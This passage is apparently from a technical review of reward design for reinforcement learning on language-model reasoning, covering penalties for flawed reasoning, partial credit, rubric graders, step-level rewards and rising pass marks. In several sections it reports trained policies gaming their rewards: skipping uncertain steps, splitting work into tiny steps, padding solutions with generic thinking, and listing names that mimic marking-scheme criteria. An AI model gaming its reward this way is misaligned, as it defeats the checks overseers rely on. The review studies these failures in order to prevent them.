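On GPQA-Diamond, more than 40% of correct answers still had flawed reasoning after training with the penalty. The benchmark's questions are multiple choice, and the training problems did little to train the policy not to guess.

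The penalty also changed how the policy wrote its solutions. Early on, both policies often made a mistake and then corrected it. Later the penalized policy did this less, and its solutions became shorter. Ding and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency. But they define a flawed solution as one with any invalid step. Read literally, that includes solutions that correct their own mistakes. Penalizing these could discourage useful self-correction on problems the policy can't get right on the first try.

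### When partial credit absorbs the learning

The experiments above don't explain why giving more credit to flawed solutions would lower the final score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) offers a possible mechanism. It shows that a policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs that start out much more likely than the best ones, and that it may learn faster if the reward treats those mediocre outputs as bad.

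Their theorem concerns a very simple policy that chooses from a fixed list of outputs. Each output has a score, called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. If the outputs have nothing in common, training changes each logit at the rate

probability of the output × advantage of the output

where the advantage is the output's reward minus the policy's average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. An excellent output that the policy almost never produces therefore gains very slowly, while a middling output that it produces half the time can gain quickly.

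In their simulation, the best output earns 1, a middling output earns 0.8, and three bad outputs earn −1. The middling output starts with a probability of 0.5 and, in the hardest version, the best one starts at 0.05. The bad outputs share the remaining 0.45. The average reward is

0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0

so the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the middling output's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so what matters is how fast a logit rises compared with the average logit, weighted by probability. That average rises at 0.135, faster than the best output's logit. The probability of the best output therefore falls at first, even though it has the highest advantage of all.

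The next table shows the same calculation with two other rewards for the middling output. The rates are relative, so +0.10 means a probability is growing by 10% of its current value per unit of training time.

| Reward for the middling output | Best output, starting rate | Middling output, starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.085 | +0.265 |
| 0 | +0.007 | +0.137 |
| −1 | +0.122 | −0.023 |

A reward of 0 corresponds to Ding and colleagues' default. It keeps the best output from becoming less likely but barely makes it more likely, and the probability of the middling output still grows much faster.

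When the middling output earns a reward of 0.8, the policy soon produces it almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the middling output's advantage is close to zero and barely changes the policy. The best output still has an advantage of about 0.2, but its probability is so small that its logit hardly moves. Shang and colleagues found that the policy stayed near the middling output for a long time, and for longer when the best output's starting probability was 0.05 than when it was 0.10 or 0.15. When they gave the middling output a reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the best output.

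According to the theorem, if the best output's starting probability is small enough, training on the true rewards takes longer than training on rewards that score the middling output as bad, and the difference can be arbitrarily large.

Shang and colleagues name three simplifications in their simulation. The policy is a simple formula instead of a neural network. It has only one problem to solve, so it can't benefit from learning on other problems. Training uses the exact average over all possible outputs, while real training uses only a sample of them. They repeated the simulation with sampled outputs and got similar results, which makes the third simplification less of a concern.

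The proved difference is also smaller than "as large as one likes" suggests. If q is the best output's starting probability, training time is at least a constant times q^(−14/13) with the true rewards and at most another constant times 1/q with the altered rewards. The difference between the two times grows without limit as q shrinks, but the ratio of the bounds doubles only when q becomes 2¹³ (8,192) times smaller. The ratio of the actual times may be much larger, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

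GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which should also reduce the problem. In a group of seven middling solutions and one best one, GRPO gives the best one an advantage of +2.65 whether the middling ones earn 0.8 or −1. But GRPO cannot reward a solution that never appears in the sample, so the main danger is that the best solutions become too rare for the policy to produce one.

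### An experiment with two instructions

Shang and colleagues then tested their prediction on language models trained with GRPO. They added the same pair of instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required the response to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

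When Qwen3-1.7B started out much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it started out about equally likely to follow either, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results.

But the all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only roughly half the runs of the main experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. In the other runs, the policy learned neither instruction. The outcome depended on whether the policy happened to produce enough fully correct responses early on, and it varied even with a fixed random seed because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. These runs used 96 responses per prompt. Ding and colleagues used groups of eight, which would contain fully correct responses far less often.

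Even with a large gap in starting probability, the policy sometimes learned both instructions at a similar rate from partial credit. This happened with another pair, in which one instruction asked for every standard punctuation mark and the other for at least seven names from a list.

None of these experiments graded reasoning. Following one of two instructions differs from reaching the right answer by an invalid step, because starting with a verb gives no practice at going through the alphabet, whereas a flawed solution may contain most of a sound one. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't show whether flawed mathematical solutions behave like the easier instruction.

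### Whether flawed solutions help or compete

In both studies, partial credit can do harm when better outputs are within reach, and strict scoring can leave a policy with too little to learn from when better outputs are very rare. But they treat different ratios as decisive. Ding and colleagues' switch depends on the ratio of complete to wrong solutions, not on the number of flawed ones. The danger Shang and colleagues describe depends on the ratio of flawed to complete solutions.

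On a hard problem the two can conflict. Suppose a group contains one complete solution, five flawed and two wrong. Wrong solutions outnumber complete ones, so with L = 1 each flawed solution still has a positive advantage, about +0.21. Yet flawed solutions are five times as common as complete ones, the situation Shang and colleagues warn about. A smaller reward for flawed solutions would lower the switch point, which may be one reason the harshest penalty in Ding and colleagues' test scored best.

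Whether a flawed solution should get credit depends on whether making flawed solutions more likely also makes complete ones more likely. Shang and colleagues prove a version of this for their simple policy. When the best and middling outputs are similar, raising the logit of one also raises the logit of the other, so credit for the middling output need not keep the policy from learning the best one. If they are similar enough, the credit becomes necessary, because a policy that learns to avoid the middling output also learns to avoid the best one and never reaches it. When raising one logit lowers the other, the policy stays stuck on the middling output for longer and in some cases never escapes.

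Two of Ding and colleagues' examples show how much flawed solutions can differ in this respect. In the problem about Bob's list, the policy assumed the wrong set and reached the right total by chance. Making that solution more likely teaches the policy to try {1, 2, ..., n} and accept a poor fit, and nothing in the solution leads to powers of 2.

In the second problem, a, b and c are distinct numbers. The equations x² + ax + 1 = 0 and x² + bx + c = 0 share a real root r, and x² + x + a = 0 and x² + cx + b = 0 share a real root s. The task is to find a + b + c. The policy found expressions for r and s that make s equal to 1/r, then used r = 1 without proving it and got the correct answer, −3. The missing proof starts from the fact that the roots of x² + ax + 1 multiply to 1, so s is also a root of it. Subtracting x² + x + a from x² + ax + 1 leaves (a − 1)(x − 1), which is zero at x = s, so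 either s = 1 or a = 1. But if a = 1, the equation x² + x + 1 = 0 has no real roots, so s = 1 and therefore r = 1. A policy that often writes the flawed version needs only a few more lines to give a complete solution.

A fixed penalty for all correct answers with flawed reasoning gives both of these the same reward. The three-level and 0–7 scales described earlier would distinguish them, but they would make the grader's task harder.

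Partial credit has helped more clearly in other fields, though there it usually goes to incomplete work rather than flawed work with a right answer. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared a pass-or-fail reward with graded ones. Only 21 of 6,000 responses passed. The responses were in groups of six, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups could give the policy a training signal, and responses that met about 90% of the marking scheme received the same 0 as useless ones. Under the graded rewards, 62.2% of responses received some credit. A response that meets 90% of a marking scheme probably has much in common with one that meets all of it, so this is the favorable case in Shang and colleagues' terms.

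*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) gave half credit to repairs that ran but did not fully fix the program. When training used a pass-or-fail reward instead, the share of repairs that compiled and were correct ended at 47.5%, down from 48.0% at an earlier checkpoint, and the share that compiled at all fell from 87.8% to 84.3%. Half credit here rewards a step that every full repair must include. That reason does not apply to a lucky guess in mathematics, because a sound solution does not require one.

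### What to measure before choosing

The most useful measurement is how often the starting policy produces complete, flawed and wrong solutions on each problem. An average over all problems can be misleading. If a policy solves half its problems soundly every time and the other half only by guessing, the average makes complete solutions look plentiful, even though there are none for the second half.

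Detecting rare complete solutions takes many attempts. If a policy solves a problem soundly 1% of the time, 64 attempts will include no complete solution about half the time. Whether a rate is high enough for training also depends on the group size. At 1%, a group of eight contains a complete solution about 8% of the time, and a group of 96 about 62% of the time. At 5%, a group of eight contains one about 34% of the time. Rewarding only complete solutions can therefore work with large groups on problems where it would fail with small ones.

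As a related check, *RLVP* (2026), which studies rewards for agents that act over many steps, recommends that developers measure how much the rewards vary within groups of solutions from the starting policy before they reward partial progress. Partial credit that produces no variation cannot help, but variation alone does not show that the credit will lead to good outputs. In Shang and colleagues' simulation, the reward that trapped the policy at a middling output had the larger variance at the start, 0.82 compared with 0.19 for the reward that led straight to the best output. Its variance collapsed later, when the policy was producing the middling output almost every time.

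It is therefore worth testing whether flawed solutions lead to complete ones. One way is to cut flawed solutions off just before the first error and have the policy continue from there many times. If it reaches a complete solution more often than when it starts from scratch, the flawed solutions contain useful work; otherwise, they are probably guesses or dead ends. This test requires little beyond generating and grading the extra solutions, but neither study tried it, so nobody has shown how well it predicts the result of training.

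The table lists a suggested starting point for each combination of measurements. These suggestions are based on the arguments above, not on a direct comparison of all the options.

| What the starting policy produces | Reward for flawed correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Almost no complete solutions, but flawed ones that it can often finish | Partial credit |
| Almost no complete solutions, and flawed ones that are mostly guesses | The same as a wrong answer, with easier or less guessable problems added |
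| Some complete solutions, but many more flawed ones | Little credit, with larger groups so that complete solutions appear |
| Mostly complete solutions | Little or none, if the grader rarely rejects sound reasoning |

These conditions change as the policy improves, so a reward that suits the first row may be wrong a few hundred steps later. Shang and colleagues cite work in which, when full success was very rare, starting with partial credit and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward alone.

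If nobody can build a grader good enough to justify any penalty for flawed reasoning, another option is the method in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026). It is meant for checks whose rejections are reliable but whose approvals are not, and it makes rejected solutions less likely while treating approved ones as unlabelled instead of correct. An answer key is such a check when the goal is sound reasoning, because a wrong answer shows that something failed but a right answer is much weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound. The method would avoid rewarding a lucky guess as a sound solution, but it could not favor a complete solution over the guess.

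Developers can compare their chosen reward with one alternative in a short trial before committing to a full run. The trial has to continue past the early phase, since in Ding and colleagues' experiment the stricter reward gave worse results at first but better results later. The model that judges the reasoning at the end should be different from the one that supplied the reward or its training labels.

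## Rewarding a graded score for the whole solution or its steps

A fixed penalty treats a lucky guess and a nearly complete derivation alike. A graded score can distinguish them, and it can also give credit for sound work that ends in a wrong answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* tests this idea in detail with the Rubric Reward Model, a small grader that scores each solution from 0 to 10 against a marking scheme for that problem.

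### Training a grader to score from 0 to 10

Yuan and colleagues built the grader in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes described earlier. Its instructions included a sample scheme with 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for carrying it out and 3 for drawing the conclusion. Each criterion had to describe something observable, such as stating that two slopes are negative reciprocals, and had to allow for any valid method. The team dropped problems that Gemini answered wrongly, which left about 9,000 out of 10,000.
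2. Gemini used the schemes to score solutions written by a small policy and by itself. The team balanced the sample so that high, middling and low scores were all well represented.
3. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to reproduce these scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score|/10.

People checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores and found 1,301 accurate. This shows that Gemini applied the schemes properly, but not that the schemes had the right criteria.

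The trained grader judges reasoning more reliably when it gives the lowest score than when it gives the highest. Among correct answers, 98.2% of those it scored 0 had flawed reasoning, but so did 17.6% of those it scored 10. Training on these scores does not discourage the flaws in solutions that scored 10.

The grader detected flaws best when any score below 10 counted as flawed, reaching an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.69. Qwen3-4B reached 0.55 with a list of flaw types but no marking scheme, and a step scorer reached 0.38.

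### Effects on the policy

Yuan and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base as policies, one with an outcome reward and the other with only the grader's score as its reward.

| Measure | Outcome reward | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: right answer within 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024: right answer and sound reasoning within 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
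| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

With 30 problems in the test, the verified pass rate rose from about 8 problems to about 19. Miracle steps fell by 71%.

Harmless errors became more common, which the team attributes to longer and more detailed solutions. For example, in the earlier problem about a point that goes through six rounds of a process, the policy trained on outcomes undid only two rounds and got the right answer by coincidence. The policy trained on graded scores proved that two rounds return any point to its starting place, which is enough to solve the problem. It then added an unnecessary check and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

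The flaw counts leave out every solution that Gemini gave a perfect score. Yuan and colleagues excluded these solutions because a reward based on such scores cannot correct them. But if training moved some flaws into solutions that get perfect scores, the table would show those flaws as gone.

The team also argues that the policy did not simply learn to pad its solutions, because longer ones were less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). This is weak evidence, since hard problems need longer solutions and produce more failures, so the correlation could be negative even if the policy padded every solution.

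### One outside model in three roles

Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores that trained the grader, and judged the reasoning in the final results. The policy could therefore have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly, and the results would then show an improvement even if the reasoning was no better.

To test Gemini as a judge, annotators read solutions with correct answers from both policies, four per problem from each. They agreed with Gemini on 88% of these solutions. Gemini passed 8 of the 152 flawed solutions from the outcome-trained policy and 1 of the 153 from the policy trained on Gemini's scores, so it did not favor that policy.

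The annotators' labels also allow a comparison that does not depend on Gemini:

| Annotators' verdict on right answers | Outcome reward | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed reasoning | 152 | 153 |
| Share flawed | 38% | 33% |

By this count, the graded score produced more sound solutions but no fewer flawed ones, and the drop in the flawed share is small enough to be chance. The remaining flaws may be milder, but this wouldn't show in the data because a harmless slip and a miracle step both get the same label. Still, the improvement is much smaller than the AIME figures suggest.

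The experiment also cannot show how much the marking schemes contributed. A grader trained on scores that Gemini gave without any scheme might have worked as well. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and say testing it would have cost too much.

### Combining the answer with the reasoning

A graded reasoning score can replace the outcome reward, as in those runs, or supplement it. The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Yuan and colleagues also tried one, with a weight of 1/4 on the answer and 3/4 on the reasoning. Other options are to multiply the two rewards or to give the weighted sum only if the answer is right.

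| Solution | Weighted sum | Product | Sum, only if the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, reasoning 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, reasoning 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Right answer, reasoning 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong answer, reasoning 0.9 | 0.675 | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, the wrong answer with good reasoning earns more than the right answer with mediocre reasoning. In general, if the answer has weight w, a wrong answer earns more than a right one when its reasoning score is higher by more than

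w/(1 − w)

For w = 1/4, a wrong answer needs a lead of 1/3. For w of 1/2 or more, it needs a lead of at least 1, so no wrong answer can earn a higher reward than a correct one.

That ranking is defensible when the reasoning score is reliable, because a long derivation with a slip in its last line may be a better example to learn from than a guess surrounded by a few true statements. A weighted sum also limits the effect of errors in answer-matching rules. If a rule rejects a complete solution because of how its answer is written, the solution still scores 0.75 with the sum, but 0 if the scores are multiplied. The sum also provides a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

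However, that signal can be mostly noise. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, seven with a reasoning score of 0.2 and one with 0.3. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer with 0.3 gets an advantage of +2.65, as large as if it were the only complete solution in the group.

Multiplying the answer score by the reasoning score is safer when the answer key is reliable and the grader is easy to fool, because a wrong answer gets no reward however impressive the writing is. A right answer without supporting reasoning also gets no reward. The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from a problem until some of its attempts have both a right answer and reasoning that the grader credits. Adding the two scores, but only for right answers, keeps some reward for lucky guesses, which may help early in training for the reasons given in the previous section.

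*LongTraceRL* (2026) compared two of these options on questions about long documents. Adding the reasoning score only when the answer was right gave an average benchmark score of 59.0. Adding it to every response gave 57.1, with worse answers and lower reasoning scores during training. The policy increasingly listed names from the documents that resembled those in the marking scheme. A list of names is easier to fake than a derivation, so the result may not apply to mathematics.

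### Graded scores when there is no answer to check

For proofs, the graded score can be the whole reward. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs in ordinary language. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write a 0–7 marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, following the method of Ma and colleagues.

Qu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B as the grader because it scored proofs nearly as well as a model six times larger and took less time. They trained the policy with GRPO, sampling 16 proofs per problem. They removed problems that the starting model already handled well or never solved. All 16 attempts failed on only 2–3% of the remaining problems.

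QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 45% on Ma and colleagues' ProofBench. When it could summarize its progress and continue for up to 2 million tokens per problem, its scores rose to 57% and 63%. The 57% on IMO-ProofBench was close to Gemini 3 Pro's score.

Graded rewards were only one part of the model's training. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters, and later training prepared it to work from its own summaries. Scores on both benchmarks rose during reinforcement learning, but there is no matching run with a pass-or-fail reward, so the value of partial credit has not been measured.

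In the preprint *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues used graded scores to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The grader could consult the source passage when scoring each weighted criterion, but the model was never given it. After training, the model earned 71.7% of the available reward on new questions. Its score from the grader rose from about 2.6 to 7.1 out of 10.

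Those scores show that the policy learned to satisfy this kind of grader. It also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks that have answer keys and are not based on the documents, which is better evidence that it learned to reason.

### The trouble with paying for each step

A score for the whole solution still gives every token the same advantage, whether its step is correct or wrong. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge each step in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

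Simple ways of rewarding correct steps fail. Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The policy improved at first, then stalled. It had learned to leave out uncertain steps.

When the reward is the fraction of steps before the first error, a policy can raise its score by skipping steps, which the reward was meant to prevent. For example, a ten-step solution with an error in step 6 earns 5/10, or 0.5. If the policy writes the same five correct steps and then jumps to the answer, it earns 5/6, or about 0.83, even if the grader marks the jump as an error. If the grader accepts the jump, the solution earns 1.

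Adding up the step scores creates different problems. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes policies that wrote many steps of general thinking, which the step scorer rated highly, without solving the problem. Under other settings, policies shortened their solutions to a single step or to almost nothing. The paper proposes judging a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. Extra good steps then don't raise the score, although leaving out a weak step still can.

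### Penalizing only what follows the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a step scorer only to find the first error in a wrong solution. Its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), gives some credit to the steps before that error and none to the rest.

Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, which came about a third of the way through on average. Liu and colleagues also had the model continue from these correct openings. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, all 32 original attempts failed, but at least one continuation reached the right answer. They generated 32 continuations from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem, so some of these successes may reflect the extra attempts.

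VPPO assigns a value of 1 to every token in a correct solution, 0.5 to tokens in the sound opening of a wrong one, and 0 to the remaining tokens. It then subtracts the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows the resulting advantages in a group of eight solutions when the sound opening makes up 40% of each wrong solution.

| Right solutions in the group | Right solutions | Sound openings of wrong solutions | Rest of wrong solutions |
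|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +0.70 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| 3 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.80 |

In the first row, the policy can learn even though every answer is wrong. In the last row, sound openings become less likely, which seems undesirable. Liu and colleagues recommend setting negative advantages on sound openings to zero for more capable models.

The policy also learned to exploit this reward. It numbers its own steps, and it began splitting its work into many small ones, which put more text before the first error. Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving no credit for the last part of each error-free opening. They made the uncredited part as long as the problem statement because that length worked best in tests.

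They compared VPPO with GRPO and with two other ways of using step scores. The figures are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Outcome plus average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Outcome, with partial reward for the share of correct steps in wrong solutions | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
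| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

All three models did worse with the average step score added to the outcome reward than with the outcome reward alone. Rewarding the share of correct steps hurt the two base models and made little difference to the third. VPPO gained 1.4 to 1.9 points and took about 10% more time per training step than GRPO.

But VPPO looks for errors only in solutions with wrong answers, so it doesn't penalize flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. In the fraction problem, "2 × 7 = 14" still earns full credit.

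### Tying criteria to steps

Xie and colleagues' Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR) method applies to both right and wrong answers. A language model checks each criterion in the marking scheme and identifies the step it applies to. Criteria for good practice share a total of 0.8 points, bonuses share 1.0, and pitfalls share −1.0. If a scheme has four criteria for good practice, meeting one of them adds 0.2 to the step concerned.

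The algorithm then normalizes each step's total against the totals for the same step number in the group's other solutions, as GRPO does with rewards. It adds the result to the ordinary advantage for the answer, but only for the tokens in that step. In the earlier group with three right answers and five wrong ones, each wrong solution has an advantage of −0.77. If one of its steps scores one standard deviation above average, the tokens in that step get +0.23, so training encourages that step and discourages the rest.

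The comparison assumes that steps with the same number do similar work. Two valid methods may do different things in step 3, and the one whose step 3 meets more criteria will gain an advantage.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (DAPO) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One total from the marking scheme | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SRaR | 72.5 | 75.8 |

These scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. For the smaller model, removing the comparison between solutions lowered the average to 56.8, because the policy collapsed to writing single-step solutions.

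Normalizing the two parts separately keeps errors in the step scores from distorting the advantage for the answer. Xie and colleagues say it also means no solution can raise its overall advantage by gaming the criteria, but the step term is part of the advantage, so meeting more criteria than the other solutions still raises it. In their test, merging the two parts lowered the average only slightly, from 72.5 to 72.1.

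The policy trained on a single total score also corrected itself repeatedly. On AIME 2025, its solutions contained an average of 25.4 self-correcting phrases, compared with 14.8 under SRaR and 0.9 before training.

The evidence about soundness comes from one solution to each of the 30 problems. A language model judged that all 14 solutions with right answers under SRaR had only correct steps, compared with 10 of 12 under a single total score. A difference of two flawed solutions is too small to show that SRaR eliminates flawed reasoning.

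### Intermediate claims that a program can check

When a program can check the facts in the steps, the reward does not need a language model to judge them. Kim, Wang and colleagues call this approach verifiable process supervision (VPS) in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* and test it mainly on chess. The policy first learned from 10,000 examples to list, in a fixed format, what each candidate move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. A program checks these claims against the rules and the output of a chess engine.

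The total reward is a sum of terms for format, the chosen move and the accuracy of the claims. During training, more weight shifts to the claims that the policy gets wrong most often. This keeps easy claims, such as whether a move is a capture, from dominating the reward once the policy has mastered them.

| Qwen3-8B on chess | Best move found | Error in predicted win rate | Chosen move matches its own analysis |
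|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Outcome reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| VPS | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |

The outcome reward improved the moves but made the analysis worse. With a second model, a version of Llama, only 31.2% of the chosen moves matched the analysis after training with the outcome reward, compared with 98.5% under VPS.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on grade-school word problems with a much smaller model. The model answered about 76% of problems correctly with either reward, but 90.5% of its calculations were correct with VPS, compared with 65.8% with the outcome reward. The final answer matched the reasoning in 88.9% of solutions with VPS and 62.1% with the outcome reward.

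These checks show that the claims are true and consistent, but not that they solve the problem. In the fraction problem, "2 × 7 = 14, so the numerator is 14" would pass both mathematical checks because the calculation is correct and the answer matches it. In chess, the engine also tests whether the analysis leads to a good move, so true but irrelevant claims are less likely to pass.

Formal proof closes this gap, at least for the reasoning it covers. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses logic questions that ask whether a statement is true, false or impossible to determine from the given facts. The policy writes one section arguing for the statement, one arguing against it, and one on why the facts might not settle it. Lean checks the formal proofs in the first two. Each section gets its own advantage, which the algorithm adds to the advantage for the final answer.

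On six benchmarks, the full system raised Qwen3-8B's average to 96.5%, compared with 92.7% for GRPO. Most of that difference came from letting the model repair failed proofs at test time. Without repairs, training with separate credit for each section reached 93.7%, one point above GRPO. GRPO added only 2.7 points to the untrained model's 90.0%, and training on random rewards reached 91.9%, so small differences in this experiment are weak evidence of a reward's quality.

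Which text received the credit made a much larger difference. Chen and colleagues measured 90.8% accuracy when they applied each section's advantage to the whole response, 86.9% when they assigned it to random stretches of text, and 72.8% when they swapped the advantages of the sections for and against the statement. All three results were worse than giving no separate credit.

A proof that Lean accepts can still support the wrong conclusion if the question was translated inaccurately, for example if the formal version leaves out a condition. Lean also cannot check the section on whether the facts settle the question, because that section contains no formal proof.

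## Raising the pass mark as the model improves

When a grader scores reasoning from 0 to 10, developers must choose a pass mark, the score a solution needs to earn the reward. The starting policy can't reach a mark that would suit the finished policy, but a mark low enough for the starting policy becomes useless once nearly every solution reaches it.

### Why a fixed mark stops working

GRPO learns from a group only when it is mixed, meaning some solutions pass and others fail. About 34% of groups of eight are mixed when 5% of solutions pass, 98% when 40% pass, and 34% again when 95% pass. The table shows how this affects an invented policy at three points in training. Each cell gives the share of solutions that reach the mark, followed by the share of mixed groups.

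| Pass mark | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% → 98% | 80% → 83% | 99% → 8% |
| 6 | 15% → 73% | 55% → 99% | 95% → 34% |
| 8 | 5% → 34% | 30% → 94% | 75% → 90% |
| 10 | 1% → 8% | 8% → 49% | 40% → 98% |

The most informative mark is 4 at first, 6 in the middle and 10 at the end. No single row works well throughout.

The figures in the table apply when all problems are equally hard. A policy that always passes half of its problems and never passes the rest has a pass rate of 50% but no mixed groups. Developers therefore need to track the share of mixed groups as well as the pass rate.

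A higher mark also changes what the policy learns from the same solutions. Suppose a group's scores are 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9 and 10. With a pass mark of 6, six solutions pass, and each has an advantage of +0.58. With a pass mark of 8, only two pass, and the solutions that scored 6 or 7 now have an advantage of −0.58. (The penalty for flawed solutions described earlier produces a similar reversal without a change of settings.)

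The difficulty remains if the pass mark is dropped and the score itself becomes the reward, because the criteria behind the score can stop distinguishing solutions. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) examined groups of solutions to medical, scientific and other questions. They found that every solution in a group received the same verdict on between 52% and 81% of the criteria. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average.

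Developers can raise the standard in four ways:

- **A higher number.** The marking scheme stays the same, but a solution needs 8 points instead of 6.
- **More weight on harder criteria.** The criteria stay the same, but the easy ones count for less.
- **New criteria.** The scheme grows, or new requirements replace those the policy has mastered.
- **Comparison.** A solution earns more by beating the policy's other solutions, so the standard rises with the policy.

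A higher number is the simplest change, but most of the experimental evidence is about the other three.

### Shifting weight to harder criteria

*RuCL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, including diagrams and charts. Gemini 3 Pro proposed 20 general criteria. The team tried them on 2,000 solutions from the starting model and kept the six that applied to at least 99% of the questions. The model already met four of the six most of the time, including those for describing only what is in the image and looking at the right part of it. It often failed the other two, which require each step to follow from earlier ones and visible evidence to support each inference.

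The reward combines the answer with the average scores on the two sets of criteria:

reasoning score = (1 − λ) × easy + λ × hard

reward = 0.7 × answer + 0.3 × reasoning score

The weight λ stays at 0 until the average easy score has been at least 0.9 for 20 consecutive training steps, then rises to 1 along an S-shaped curve. A solution that has the right answer and meets every easy criterion but only one of the hard ones gets a reward of 1 while λ is 0 and 0.85 when λ reaches 1. A group in which every solution has the right answer and meets the easy criteria gives no training signal while λ is 0, but it can give one once λ starts to rise.

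At λ = 1 the easy criteria have no weight, so the reward doesn't directly penalize the policy for getting worse at them. In this run the easy scores stayed high, perhaps because coherent reasoning about an image depends on reading it correctly.

| Training reward | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.2 |
| Answer only | 57.1 |
| Answer plus all six criteria, equally weighted | 57.6 |
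| Weight shifted in a straight line | 58.4 |
| Weight shifted along an S-shaped curve | 60.1 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the S-shaped curve's advantage to its reaching full weight sooner, which leaves more training time under the final standard. If so, a run with the hard criteria at full weight from the start would be an important comparison, but their ablation does not include one. About half of the S-shaped curve's lead over the straight line comes from a single object-counting benchmark. The published table also misstates the average score for equal weighting on three general benchmarks as 59.29, when the correct average is 60.85. All these figures measure answer accuracy, so they do not show how much the reasoning improved.

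The paper also offers a statistical reason to begin with easy criteria. For a criterion that solutions meet with probability p, the noise in the reward relative to its average is

√(1/p − 1)

This is about 4.4 when 5% of solutions meet the criterion, 1 when half do, and 0.3 when 90% do. The formula shows why a very hard criterion is a poor place to start. But it can't be used to tell when a standard has become too low, because it gives the best possible value, zero, to a criterion that every solution meets, and GRPO learns nothing from such a criterion.

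Yazdani and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each criterion instead of sorting criteria into two sets. They borrow item response theory, which test designers use to work out how much a right answer to each exam question reveals about a student. A criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good solutions from poor ones. A solution of quality z meets the criterion with probability

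Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Take a criterion with difficulty 1. If its discrimination is 2, solutions of quality 0, 1 and 2 meet it 2%, 50% and 98% of the time. If its discrimination is 0.5, they meet it 31%, 50% and 69% of the time, so a single verdict reveals much less.

The reward is the estimate of a solution's quality that best fits all its verdicts, pulled slightly toward the average. A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination of each criterion from its wording, and every training step updates the network with the latest verdicts. As the policy masters a criterion, the criterion's estimated difficulty should fall, and meeting it is then weaker evidence of quality.

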